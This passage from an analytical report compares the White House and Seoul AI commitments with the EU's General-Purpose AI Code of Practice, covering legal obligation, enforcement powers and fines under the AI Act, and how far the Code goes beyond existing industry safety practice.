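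Article 56 also used to give the Commission a much stronger option. The Commission could approve a code through an implementing act, a binding measure that it adopts under powers in the main law, and "give it a general validity within the Union" (original wording reproduced in Springlex, 2024). The Act did not define "general validity", but on one reading it would have made the Code the only acceptable way to show compliance, even for firms that had refused to sign.

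The Commission does not appear to have used this power and no longer has it. It still describes the Code as voluntary, and its finding that the Code was adequate was a separate, weaker step. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) records that the EU amended the Act in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The amended version of the EU AI Act's *Article 56* no longer contains the general-validity clause.

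The amended article keeps one binding fallback. The Commission may impose common rules for Articles 53 and 55 if no code was ready by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office finds the code inadequate. The Code met the deadline and passed the assessment, so the AI Office would presumably have to reverse its assessment before the Commission could impose such rules.

### Does signing create a presumption of compliance?

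Under the Act, the regulator presumes compliance only when a firm meets a published harmonised standard, and only for the duties that standard covers. Following the Code gives a firm good evidence of compliance but no such presumption, and the Commission still decides case by case. Samwald and colleagues therefore caution that adherence is not "conclusive evidence". A signature alone is weaker evidence, since it shows only that the firm intends to follow the Code.

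In practice, the difference between a presumption and strong evidence may be small. The Commission has found that the Code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, so fining a firm that had followed every measure would be awkward. A dispute is more likely to begin with one of the Code's imprecise terms. If a firm believes its tests are "state of the art" and the AI Office disagrees, the question is whether the firm followed the Code, and a presumption would not settle that.

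Law firms described the effect of signing differently when the Code came out. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* correctly stated that the Code does not create legally binding obligations. William Fry's *EU Publishes Final Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* described signatories as "shielded from regulatory scrutiny for a year, even if non-compliant", while non-signatories had "no such protection".

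In its questions and answers on the Code, the European Commission said that some signatories would not carry out every commitment as soon as they signed. During the first year, the AI Office would treat these firms as acting in good faith and would not reproach them for violating the Act. It also planned to work closely with them, which involves a fair amount of scrutiny. The Commission could not fine any firm that year, signatory or not, because its power to fine had not yet begun. That arrangement has ended, and the Commission has stated that it will use fines to enforce full compliance.

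### What signing changes

The main benefit of signing is a simpler relationship with the regulator. In its guidance on signing, the European Commission promises to focus its enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the Code, so they know in advance what the AI Office will check. The Commission also says that signatories earn more trust by being open about their methods.

A firm that has not signed the Code must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they meet the Act. The Commission gives the example of a "gap analysis", which compares the firm's measures with the Code's. It also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for model access throughout a model's lifecycle, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply and will typically want more detail, including about any changes to the model.

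The gap analysis gives the Code some influence over firms that have rejected it. A provider that refuses to sign because it dislikes the Code's security measures may still have to go through them one by one, describe what it does instead and argue that this is good enough. The provider can choose another method, but the Code is the obvious benchmark for judging that method.

A firm can also sign individual chapters of the Code. Article 56 provides for partial signing only where a provider without systemic-risk models limits itself to the duties in Article 53. The European Commission has nevertheless let xAI sign only the Safety and Security chapter, but says xAI must show by other adequate means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

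The Commission asks a senior executive, or someone else with authority to bind the provider, to sign the form. But it also says that the Code "does not impose obligations" or extend the Act's existing ones, a claim that Meta disputed when it refused to sign. These positions are compatible if the signature commits the firm to a way of proving compliance with the Act. The AI Office can then assess the firm's conduct against the Code, but any fine must be based on the Act.

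### Three late reports

Suppose a provider learns on 1 October 2026 that its systemic-risk model, on the EU market since the spring, was involved in a person's death. The Code requires a first report within 10 days, while Article 55 of the AI Act requires the provider to report without undue delay but sets no number of days.

In the first case, the provider has signed the Code and reports on the fourteenth day. It spent the extra time checking logs to establish what the model had done, and the Commission accepts that the delay was not undue. The provider has broken Measure 9.3 of the Code but has complied with the Act. The European Commission's *Article 101*, the official text of the article on fines, lists four grounds for a fine:

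- infringing the relevant provisions of the Act;
- failing to comply with a request for documents or information, or supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- failing to comply with a measure that the Commission has requested;
- failing to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

Breaking a code of practice is not on the list of grounds for a fine, so the Commission cannot fine the provider for the four extra days. It can ask what went wrong, and it can fine the provider for a misleading answer to a formal request. The provider also has weaker evidence of compliance, because it can no longer point to a clean record under the Code. If it keeps missing the deadline, it may have to show by other means that its reporting is adequate.

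Some departures from a measure are not failings of this kind. In the Code's recitals, Samwald and colleagues state that an alternative method deserves recognition if it achieves equal or better safety more efficiently. A provider could use that argument to defend a new kind of test, but it would be little help to a provider that simply reported late.

In the second case, a signatory waits three months to report the death and has no good reason for the delay. It has broken both the Code and the Act. Any fine would be for infringing Article 55, but the Code could still affect the outcome. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. A provider that had agreed to report within 10 days could hardly claim that it did not know it had to report quickly.

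The Code could then affect the size of the fine. Article 101 requires the Commission to take into account commitments that the provider made in relevant codes of practice. The Commission has indicated that it may treat commitments implemented in line with the Code as a mitigating factor. That makes sense for a firm that kept most of its commitments and broke one, but it makes much less sense for a firm that signed up to a reporting deadline and then ignored it for months. Article 101 does not limit the commitments to lowering a fine, so the Commission could arguably treat the broken promise as a reason for a higher one.

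In the third case, the provider has not signed the Code and also waits three months to report. It has broken no promise, but it has infringed Article 55 in the same way as the signatory and faces the same maximum fine. It has no Code commitments to offer in mitigation. It should already have explained to the AI Office how its own procedures meet the Act, and the Commission can compare the delay with what it described. The Code's 10-day deadline would be a natural benchmark, although it does not bind this provider. If the provider had reported on the fourteenth day, with the same good reason as the provider in the first case, it would have broken neither a promise nor the law.

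### Can a firm leave the Code?

A signatory may withdraw at any time, according to the Commission's guidance on signing, but its duties under Articles 53 and 55 continue. The firm loses the simpler way of demonstrating compliance, so it must explain its alternative measures and expect more questions. Withdrawing does not undo an earlier infringement. If the signatory in the second case had left the Code after a month of silence, it would still have been late under the Act.

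The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, and the Commission will invite signatories to sign any new version. A firm that signed the 2025 text could decline to sign a stricter one. It is unclear how long the 2025 text would then remain useful as evidence, particularly if the update responded to a risk that the earlier text had missed.

A firm can leave the White House or Seoul commitments without following any procedure. The Seoul firms promised to explain changes to their approaches, so a firm that quietly dropped its Framework would break that promise as well. A firm that announced its departure from either pledge and gave its reasons would face criticism and perhaps lose some customers, but no general duty like the one in Article 55 would still bind it.

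### The obligation scores

| Instrument | Obligation |
| --- | --- |
| White House commitments | 1 |
| Seoul commitments | 1 |
| Code, text alone | 2 |
| Code with the Act behind it | 3 |

The White House and Seoul commitments each score 1 because they are public promises and neither text disclaims an intention to be legally bound. The possibility of an FTC case does not raise either score to 2, because deception law applies to almost anything a company tells American consumers and gives the pledges no special legal status.

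The Code's text scores 2 because adherence is voluntary but has legal consequences. Adherence gives a firm a recognized way to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission must consider the firm's commitments if it sets a fine. A strict scorer might give the text a 1, since both consequences come from the Act and would disappear without it. A 2 seems fairer because these consequences depend on the firm's choice to sign, while the duties in Articles 53 and 55 apply whether or not it signs.

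The Code scores 3 on obligation when read together with the Act, but that score reflects the Act's broad duties. The exact deadlines and security measures that earned the Code its high marks for precision score only 2 on obligation. The Commission can fine a provider for undue delay in reporting a death, but not merely for missing the Code's ten-day deadline.

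## Who can interpret, investigate and punish?

The White House commitments give no outsider the job of checking whether firms keep them, and the Seoul commitments leave each firm to decide how much to tell its government. Signatories of the Code promise to report regularly to the AI Office. Under the Act, the Commission can also demand documents, test a model, have it withdrawn from the EU market and fine its provider.

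### Why parties hand over authority

An outside body can make a promise more credible. Suppose each of two developers would hold back a dangerous model for six months if it were sure the other would too. If neither can see what the other is doing, each has reason to fear a surprise launch and may release early. An inspector with access to both firms could reassure them. The legal scholar Guzman finds it puzzling that states often leave monitoring and dispute settlement out of their agreements, because the omission makes their commitments less credible.

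An outside body can also fill gaps in a text. Abbott and colleagues give the example of European competition law. The drafters of the Treaty of Rome, which founded the European Economic Community, banned price-fixing explicitly because they could identify it in advance. For conduct they could not foresee, they added a general ban on agreements that distort competition and left the European Court to apply it. The courts and the Community's other institutions built a rich body of law on that vague phrase. A court can also settle disputes about what a rule means, and it must give reasons that would apply to anyone in the same position.

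The main drawback of delegation is a loss of control. Outside bodies have their own interests and may read a rule in ways the parties never wanted, so the parties often try to limit the power they hand over. At the 1998 conference that approved a charter for an international criminal court, the United States pressed for "clear, precise, and specific definitions" of each offense, because looser wording would have left more for the court to decide. Delegation can also slow adaptation. A firm that could rewrite its own safety policy in a week may have to persuade a regulator first, and by then the tests it wants to replace may be useless.

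This theory fits the Code imperfectly because states that sign a treaty delegate power over themselves, whereas the EU's legislators gave the AI Office power over firms that had not asked for it. A firm can leave the Code at any time, but it remains under the AI Office's authority as long as it offers its models in the EU.

### What the two pledges delegate

The White House text creates no monitoring body. The firms promised a forum for sharing information with one another and with governments, but they could run it themselves, and the text gives it no power to judge its members. Outside red-teamers test the models, but the firm can choose them. They look for faults in a model, and the text gives them no role in checking whether the firm has kept its other commitments.

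The Seoul text gives governments a larger part. Firms are supposed to share details with their home governments and, when setting their risk thresholds, to take input from "trusted actors", including those governments. Both clauses contain the words "as appropriate". The firms also promised to explain how, "if at all", they involve outsiders in assessing their models' risks and their own adherence to their Frameworks, so a firm that involves no outsiders can satisfy that clause by saying so.

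Voluntary testing by government institutes supplies some of what the pledges lack. The UK set up its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, in November 2023. Its American counterpart signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for access to major models before and after release. Such institutes can use classified knowledge about weapons that a firm's own testers may not have, and they do not depend on the firm for income. But they cannot order a firm to hand over a model, allow more than three days for tests or act on the results. These arrangements are separate from the two pledges, so they do not count towards the scores below.

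### How a case would begin

Suppose a Dutch company sells a programming assistant built on another firm's systemic-risk model. After an update to the model, the company's engineers notice that it writes working attack code for almost anyone who asks.

The Act calls the Dutch company a downstream provider, and Article 89 gives it the right to complain to the AI Office. The Commission opened a channel for such complaints two days before its enforcement powers began. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires the company to identify itself, explain why it qualifies and give the Commission enough information to assess the alleged infringement. The Commission also runs a tool that lets whistleblowers with a professional connection to a provider report anonymously.

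Article 89 does not give this right to complain to academics or members of the public who find the same fault. That restriction could matter, because Abbott and colleagues report that legal institutions appear to become more expansive when private parties can bring cases. A complaint does not establish that the provider broke the law, but the legal news site Mondaq notes that a well-supported one can give the AI Office the facts it needs to open an inquiry.

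The AI Office can act without a complaint. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 89*, it may take "the necessary actions" to monitor providers, including their adherence to approved codes of practice. It can also investigate at the request of the national authorities that police the market for AI products, according to the European Commission's *Recital 162*.

A warning might come instead from the Act's scientific panel, whose 60 independent experts serve two-year terms, according to era.gv.at's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026). Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The alert must set out the facts and the reasons. The Commission "may" then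 use its powers after informing the AI Board, but the panel cannot make it act.

### Investigation

The AI Office would probably start by talking to the provider. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as a first tool of choice and reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

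If the provider's answers were unsatisfactory, the Commission could send a request for information, a power it first used on 29 August 2026. The European Commission's *Article 91* lets it request the documentation that providers must keep under Articles 53 and 55, and any other information needed to assess compliance. In the Dutch case, the Commission might ask for the results of safety tests from before and after the update. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information and the deadline, and warn of the fines for a wrong or misleading answer. The provider's lawyers may reply for it, but the provider remains responsible for any errors.

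Article 92 of the AI Act allows the Commission to evaluate a model itself if the information gathered so far is insufficient to assess compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. The AI Office must consult the AI Board first. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and it can request access to the model, including its source code.

The rules on access are strong. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the detailed procedures, says what evaluators may ask to use, including the model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it. They can be given every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation. This stops the provider from seeing which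 dangerous abilities the evaluators test for.

The regulation also tries to keep the experts independent. Before appointing one, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with the provider, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. The provider may object if it thinks an expert fails the independence criteria. Independence could be hard to enforce, since many of the people who know how to test frontier models have worked for or with the firms that make them.

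### Measures, fines and the courts

If the evaluation confirmed the fault, the Commission could ask the provider to fix it. The European Commission's *Article 93* uses the mild word "request", but failing to comply with such a request is a ground for a fine. The Commission may request three kinds of measure where they are "necessary and appropriate":

- steps to comply with Article 53, on documentation and copyright, or Article 54, on representatives in the EU;
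- mitigation of a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern";
- restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it.

The first item in Article 93's list omits Article 55, which contains the safety duties. The Commission must therefore evaluate a model before it can request mitigation. Article 93 does not require an evaluation before a recall, so on paper the Commission can use the harshest measure more easily than a milder one. Proportionality, a general principle of EU law, should prevent it from recalling a model that new safeguards would make acceptable.

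The provider can avoid this by offering its own solution. In the Dutch case, it might promise to restore the old safeguards and let an outside tester check them. Under the Act, the Commission can make such a promise binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. If the provider breaks the promise, the Commission can reopen any proceedings it has closed. Neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments provide a way to turn a firm's voluntary offer into a legal duty.

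The implementing regulation adds a power that Article 93 does not mention. In urgent cases where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, the Commission can order interim measures on the basis of a prima facie infringement, meaning one that looks likely at first sight. These measures can include keeping a model off the market, and the Commission can order them before it opens formal proceedings. A provider's obvious objection would be that the Act required the Commission to adopt "detailed arrangements" and "procedural safeguards", and that a power to block a launch is neither.

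According to the European Commission, Article 101 also allows it to fine the provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The EUR 15 million limit is the higher one for providers with a turnover below EUR 500 million. A provider with a turnover of EUR 100 million could therefore be fined up to 15 percent of its turnover. With a turnover of EUR 40 billion, the maximum fine would be EUR 1.2 billion.

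Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings. The implementing regulation gives the provider at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The provider's outside lawyers and technical experts can see most of the case file under confidentiality terms. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose the fine. Each step in the investigation restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, and time during a pending court case does not count.

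The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. It is also the final authority on what the Act means, so the AI Office's reading of Article 55 is provisional. The Court could hold that a provider's safeguards were adequate even if the AI Office thought they fell well short of the state of the art.

### When the powers apply

The AI Office's powers over a model depend on when the model went on the EU market.

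| When the model went on the EU market | Provider must comply from | AI Office can enforce from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2027 |
| From 2 August 2025 to 1 August 2026 | Release | 2 August 2026 |
| From 2 August 2026 | Release | Release |

The exemption for older models is generous, but it matters less each month because leading developers have already replaced most of the models it covers. It is harder to say whether the Commission can punish breaches from the year when providers had duties but the AI Office had no enforcement powers. If a provider failed to report a serious incident in November 2025 and corrected the failure in March 2026, the five-year limit would not prevent a fine, and the implementing regulation does not exclude conduct from that year. But the provider could argue that the Commission should not punish conduct that ended before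 it had the power to do so.

### The Signatory Taskforce

Signatories and the AI Office also discuss the meaning of the Code less formally, in the Signatory Taskforce. The European Commission says that signatories established it to help apply the Code coherently. The AI Office chairs the Taskforce, and a document called the Vademecum contains its rules of procedure and member list. Membership is optional, but most signatories have joined, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*. Bertuzzi (2026) reported for MLex that the members include OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, and that they first met in late January 2026.

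The taskforce can affect the Code's meaning, as its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, shows. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, the participants discussed "marginal-risk" clauses. Such a clause in a firm's Framework lets the firm go ahead with a more capable model if a competitor has already deployed a potentially unsafe one. The usual justification is that another dangerous model adds little danger when a similar one is already available. The AI Office told the firms they should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

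That statement does not bind anyone, and "exceptional" is another term open to interpretation. Still, a signatory that relied on such a clause for every release would now struggle to claim it had misunderstood the regulator. The European Commission has also said that the AI Office may issue guidance to clarify concepts relevant to the Code. The meetings and the guidance could clarify "state of the art" as decades of cases clarified competition law, and much more quickly. But only signatories can be members, and a regulator that discusses its rules mainly with the firms it regulates may come to share their view of what is reasonable.

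### No licence, and much discretion

Providers do not need the AI Office's approval to release a model. A signatory usually only has to send the Office its Model Report by the day of release, whereas a drug company must wait for authorisation before it sells a new medicine in the EU. The AI Office may therefore read about a risk when millions of people are already using the model, and it is up to the Commission to show that something is wrong.

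Firms set their own risk tiers under the Code, so reviewing their paperwork is of limited use. To act against a provider that had kept to a lenient tier, the AI Office would have to argue that the tier itself was unacceptable, or that the provider had failed to mitigate a systemic risk as Article 55 requires. Both arguments depend on technical judgments that a well-funded provider can contest.

Under nearly all the provisions on alerts, requests, evaluations, measures and fines, the Commission "may" act. If it opens proceedings because of a complaint, it must hear the complainant before closing them. The implementing regulation contains no similar safeguard for a complainant if the Commission never opens proceedings. The courts are therefore a better check on excessive enforcement by the AI Office than on weak enforcement.

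### Staff and independence

A Commission official told Soares (2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*) that the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026. Its regulation and compliance team had 34 people and its AI safety team 38. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts to handle the new enforcement tasks, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an AI risk organization, said only about 35 people were working on enforcement and argued that they should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models.

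The 72 people in the two teams could probably read the Model Reports of a handful of providers with some care. Carrying out several in-depth evaluations at once would be much harder, particularly if each involved weights, source code and a provider determined to contest the findings. The outside experts should help, but AI Office staff must still select them, brief them and turn their results into a case that would hold up in court.

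The AI Office's independence is open to question because it is part of the European Commission, which also negotiates the EU's trade agreements. By contrast, EU law requires national data protection authorities to act with complete independence. American firms make most of the leading models, so a large fine under the Act could quickly lead to a trade dispute. Soares reports that after the Commission announced an EUR 890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on large online platforms, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price".

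Pressure from Washington did not stop the Commission from announcing the fine against Google, but the threat of retaliation could still influence which AI cases it opens. Outsiders would find this hard to detect, because there is little to examine when no case is opened. Researchers and civil society organizations evidently saw a risk that the Commission would hesitate. Before enforcement began, they urged its president to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve". One argument for keeping the AI Office within the Commission is that a small stand-alone agency, though perhaps freer of trade politics, would lack the Commission's legal staff and long experience of fining large companies.

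### The delegation scores

| Instrument | Delegation |
| --- | --- |
| White House commitments | 0 |
| Seoul commitments | 1 |
| Code, text alone | 1 |
| Code with the Act behind it | 3 |

The White House commitments score 0 because no third party has a role in interpreting, monitoring or enforcing them. The score is slightly harsh, since the text mentions outside red-teamers and governments, but it doesn't give either the task of overseeing the firms' promises. The Seoul commitments score 1 because home governments may receive details of how firms carry them out.

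The Code's text also scores 1, although it provides for far more reporting than the Seoul text. The AI Office receives Frameworks, Model Reports and incident reports, and signatories promise to keep further records that the Office can request. That promise comes close to a 2, but the text alone does not let the AI Office compel a signatory that refuses. This is roughly confidential monitoring, which Abbott and colleagues place third from the bottom of their eight levels of authority to make and implement rules.

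The Code, backed by the Act, scores 3 because the Commission can investigate a provider, find an infringement and impose a fine. The Commission would have these powers even if no firm had signed the Code. The shortage of staff and the doubts about independence do not lower the score, because Abbott and colleagues distinguish a body's authority from how effectively it acts.

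## Does the Code ask for more than firms were already doing?

Most of the Code's safety measures resembled something already in several firms' published policies. No single firm seems to have had all of them, and a few duties were new to nearly every firm. The Code therefore requires much more change from some firms than from others.

### Legal form and depth

The Code's high scores for obligation and delegation do not show that it demands much. Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, argued that states trade off whether an agreement is legally binding, how much it demands, and how closely anyone monitors it. A government may insist on terms that are easy to meet when they are binding and closely monitored, but accept a more ambitious target in a declaration that no court can enforce.

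Two agreements in his article illustrate the range. The United States described its 2002 arms treaty with Russia as legally binding and said it codified deep cuts, but the two presidents had already announced those cuts. The 1988 Basel Accord on how much capital banks should hold has no legal force, yet many countries implemented it.

If the same trade-off applies to firms, we would expect developers facing fines under the Act to have pressed for softer wording in the Code. They did so when a draft was published, and the final text weakened the duty they wanted softened. But the incident-reporting rules became stricter over the same months, so firms did not get softer wording throughout. The analogy is also imperfect, because a developer cannot escape the Act by refusing to sign the Code.

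Unlike the scheme behind the scores in this comparison, Raustiala's treats legality as all or nothing. He would presumably call the Code a pledge and the Act binding law, with no halfway score for the Code's text. His scheme also leaves out precision, because he thinks the value of exact rules depends on who reviews the parties' conduct.

Finnemore and Toope (2001), in *Alternatives to “Legalization”*, objected more broadly that the three-part definition of legalization is "unnecessarily narrow", because law is part of a society's practices, beliefs and traditions. They would also ask whether people see a rule as legitimate and whether it fits what they already do. An engineer might follow one of the Code's testing rules because it matches her profession's idea of careful work, but the scores for obligation and delegation would not reflect that reason.

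Theorists disagree about what it means for depth when a rule matches existing practice. Downs and colleagues consider such a rule shallow and think good compliance with it proves little. For Finnemore and Toope, the match may be part of the reason the rule works. Suppose several developers already test for biological risks out of habit, and the Code only writes the habit down. The rule changes nothing in the first year, but if a rival skips the tests in the third year to launch early, the written rule may stop the others from following. Measuring depth only on the day of signing would miss this effect.

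### What the firms' own documents contained

The main evidence on what firms were already doing comes from Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*. They searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, for passages relevant to each safety and security measure in the Code's third draft, from March 2025. The documents included Frameworks and model cards (developers' reports on individual models). For most of the measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies.

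That is good evidence against the claim that the drafters invented most of the Code, but weaker evidence that the industry was already following it. A measure could pass this test with passages from only five of more than a dozen companies, so most could have written nothing about it. For the remaining measures, the search found passages from at most four companies.

A relevant passage can also fall well short of what the Code requires. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) summarizes OpenAI's policy as engaging independent third parties to evaluate its models "when warranted". This is relevant to the Code's rule on outside evaluators, but OpenAI decides when outside testing is warranted, whereas the Code requires it unless one of two exceptions applies.

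Stelling and colleagues did not claim to show legal compliance, and they took no position on whether the Code or the companies' policies were good. Their method measures what firms say, so the count could be too high if a firm promises a test and never runs it, or too low if a firm runs a test without publishing anything. They also worked from a draft with 16 safety and security commitments, which the final version reorganized into ten, so their results apply to it only roughly.

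### Can the Code still go "far beyond" industry practice?

CSET (2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, judging that the final chapter sets a minimum standard that "goes far beyond current industry practices". It relied on outside assessments of the leading developers, which found that almost none defined an acceptable level of risk. In one assessment, fewer than half of the firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities such as help with biological or cyber terrorism, and even those tests seemed to lack validity.

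Both findings can be true, because one concerns how many firms follow each measure and the other concerns how much each firm does. For example, 12 developers might each follow five of a code's ten measures, with their choices spread so that six developers follow each measure. A mapping would then show ample precedent for every measure, even though each developer would still have to double the number of measures it follows.

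Real Frameworks show a similar pattern. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which shares its lead author with the mapping, scored 12 Frameworks between 8 percent (Cohere) and 34 percent (Anthropic). A firm that combined its peers' best practices could reach 54 percent. The gap between the median and that combined score was widest in risk governance (who in the firm makes decisions and who checks them). The median there was 20 percent, and the combined score was 75 percent.

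These percentages confirm that good practices were scattered across firms, which must be true for both conclusions to hold. They do not measure how far firms were from complying with the Code. The 65 criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and a firm could comply with the Code while scoring far below 100%.

CSET also made the stronger claim that the chapter is significantly more rigorous than current *best* practices. Its evidence supports this claim less well. If fewer than half of the firms test properly for dangerous capabilities, the typical firm is doing badly, but the best one may be doing nearly everything the Code asks for in such testing.

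### Which duties were new?

The table sorts the Code's main safety duties by how familiar they were when it came out in July 2025. The sorting is a judgment made for this comparison, based partly on two November and December 2025 reviews of company policies. A practice that was still missing then was almost certainly missing in July, but one that the reviews found could have been adopted in response to the Code.

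| Group | Duties |
| --- | --- |
| Already common | Writing a Framework; testing for weapons and cyber risks; ordinary computer security |
| Common, but now owed to a regulator | Reporting on a model's tests and safeguards |
| New for most or all firms | Deadlines for incident reports; giving outside evaluators the least-safeguarded versions; forecasting the next risk tier; measurable tiers; independent risk oversight and audit; testing for harmful manipulation |

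Some of what the Code asks for was already common. At least 12 companies had published or announced a Framework by November 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Most Frameworks covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyber capabilities and autonomous behavior. The Code's general security measures include multi-factor authentication, email filtering and regular software updates, which any large technology company would be expected to have. The more specialized protections for model weights, such as a register of every copy, may have been less widespread.

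Developers were already publishing model cards before the Code. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI promised summaries of its evaluations and safeguards for its more dangerous models, with redactions for security or proprietary reasons. A signatory of the Code must give its Model Report to the regulator, the AI Office, without redactions unless national security law requires them, so it cannot withhold test results for commercial reasons.

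A few firms had also promised to tell governments about dangerous models. Anthropic would notify the US government if a model needed stronger protections than the company's second safety level, and Google DeepMind would share information with authorities when a model reached one of its critical capability levels. OpenAI had no written requirement to notify anyone outside the company if a model exceeded its threshold for unacceptable risk. The Code requires firms to report on every model with systemic risk, regardless of how dangerous they think it is.

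Some of the Model Report's contents go beyond a model card and arguably belong in the last group. The Code requires the firm to state the conditions under which its case for the model's safety would stop holding. The firm must also describe in broad terms how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, including any use of other AI models to do so. Few developers would publish these plans, because competitors could read them.

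The clearest example of a requirement that is new for most or all firms is the forecast. For each systemic risk with defined tiers, a firm must estimate in its Framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the firm must explain its assumptions.

Suppose a developer writes in January that its models will probably reach its next cyber tier in about 18 months, and one of them reaches it in May. The developer then has less time than it expected to prepare the safeguards for that tier, and the AI Office has a reason to doubt its other forecasts. The Frameworks of 2025 could hardly have supported such forecasts, because a firm cannot sensibly predict when its models will reach a threshold it has not defined. All 12 firms scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they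 would tolerate, and many of their thresholds used words like "severe" with no measurable condition.

This also limits the credit the Code deserves for fixing tiers in advance. CSET argued that the tiers stop firms from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. But a signatory can update its Framework, as long as it records how and why in a changelog and sends the new version to the AI Office within five business days. The Code makes a late change visible to the regulator but does not forbid it. That is still an improvement, since *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that some firms had weakened their commitments without clear justification.

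The Code's requirement to give outside evaluators access is new mainly because it is a standing duty. Developers had already let outsiders test their models, but on terms the developers chose. Signatories must now give evaluators access after release and publish the criteria for selecting them. Access to the version with the fewest safeguards matters because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to answer it. A tester who sees only refusals learns how well the safeguards worked during the test, but not what someone who stole the weights and removed the safeguards could do. Signatories may not train their models on evaluators' tests without the evaluators' permission. The access duty does not apply to a model that counts as similarly safe or safer for the risk in question.

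Deadlines for reporting incidents had almost no precedent among AI developers. The closest example in the Future of Life Institute's comparison is the Chinese developer Z.ai's policy of promptly telling a regulator when tests show that a model exceeds its threshold for unacceptable risk. The Code's deadlines instead apply to harm that has already happened. Large companies already face a similar deadline under EU data protection law, which gives them 72 hours to report most breaches of personal data. The Act itself requires incident reports, so the Code adds only the fixed number of days.

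The firms differ most in governance. The simplest way to satisfy the Code on this point is to give risk monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or products, and to assign someone to assure the board that the process works. Anthropic had a Responsible Scaling Officer with defined duties, and OpenAI's board had a safety committee that could reverse management's decisions. The Future of Life Institute found no oversight body in xAI's policy and no mention of audits in Meta's. In the larger assessment, seven of the 12 firms scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive risk officer was also zero.

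Anthropic could probably meet the Code's governance measures with modest changes, while xAI would have had to create new roles. Raustiala similarly argues that treaties tend to ask more of weaker states because powerful states shape the terms. He adds that the states that would have to change the most are the least likely to join.

### Why the baseline moves

How much the Code adds to existing practice also depends on the date of the comparison. In May 2024, a duty to write a Framework would have been new for most developers. The Seoul firms then promised to write one, and over half of the 12 companies with Frameworks announced theirs in 2025. By the time the Code required a Framework, the duty added little for them. The Seoul commitments may have done more than the Code to establish the practice, even though no statute backed them.

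The Code may also have influenced firms before it was finished. Its second and third drafts were public in the months when many firms were writing their Frameworks, and providers had been commenting since the first draft. Some of the precedents Stelling and colleagues found could therefore be early responses to the drafts. Firms also influenced the Code, because the drafters could see what the leading firms had already published and consulted those firms directly.

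Harmful manipulation is the most suggestive example. Few Frameworks covered it before the Code required signatories to assess it. Google then added it to its Framework in September 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on how much they disclose, noted that the addition directly matched the Code. Several developers updated their Frameworks that year to cover manipulation, misalignment or models that copy themselves, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The Code is a plausible cause, but growing research on these risks could have led firms to make the same changes.

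The Code's standard also moves, because the "state of the art" advances as leading developers improve. The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that neither the Code nor the Act settles who decides what counts as state of the art, or how to resolve competing claims. It proposes that a wider community of experts drive the process. If the firms dominate it, standards could also fall. Several of the 12 Frameworks measured risk relative to competitors' models, which would let firms lower their standards together.

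### American state laws

California has made this question even harder to answer. Its SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first American state law specifically for frontier models. According to *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of safety rules and cases, Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish a Framework that also covers models they use only internally. They face fines of up to $1 million for each violation of their own Framework, although it is legally unclear what would count as a violation.

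New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 partly overlap with the California law. Most leading developers are American, so several of the firms with the most to report to the EU also have duties under US state laws.

California's SB 53 requires Frameworks to be public and the Code does not, which helps to separate their effects. If an American signatory posts its full Framework online in 2026, SB 53 is a more likely explanation than the Code. But SB 53 cannot explain a signatory starting to send unredacted test results to the AI Office.

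### Estimating the Code's own effect

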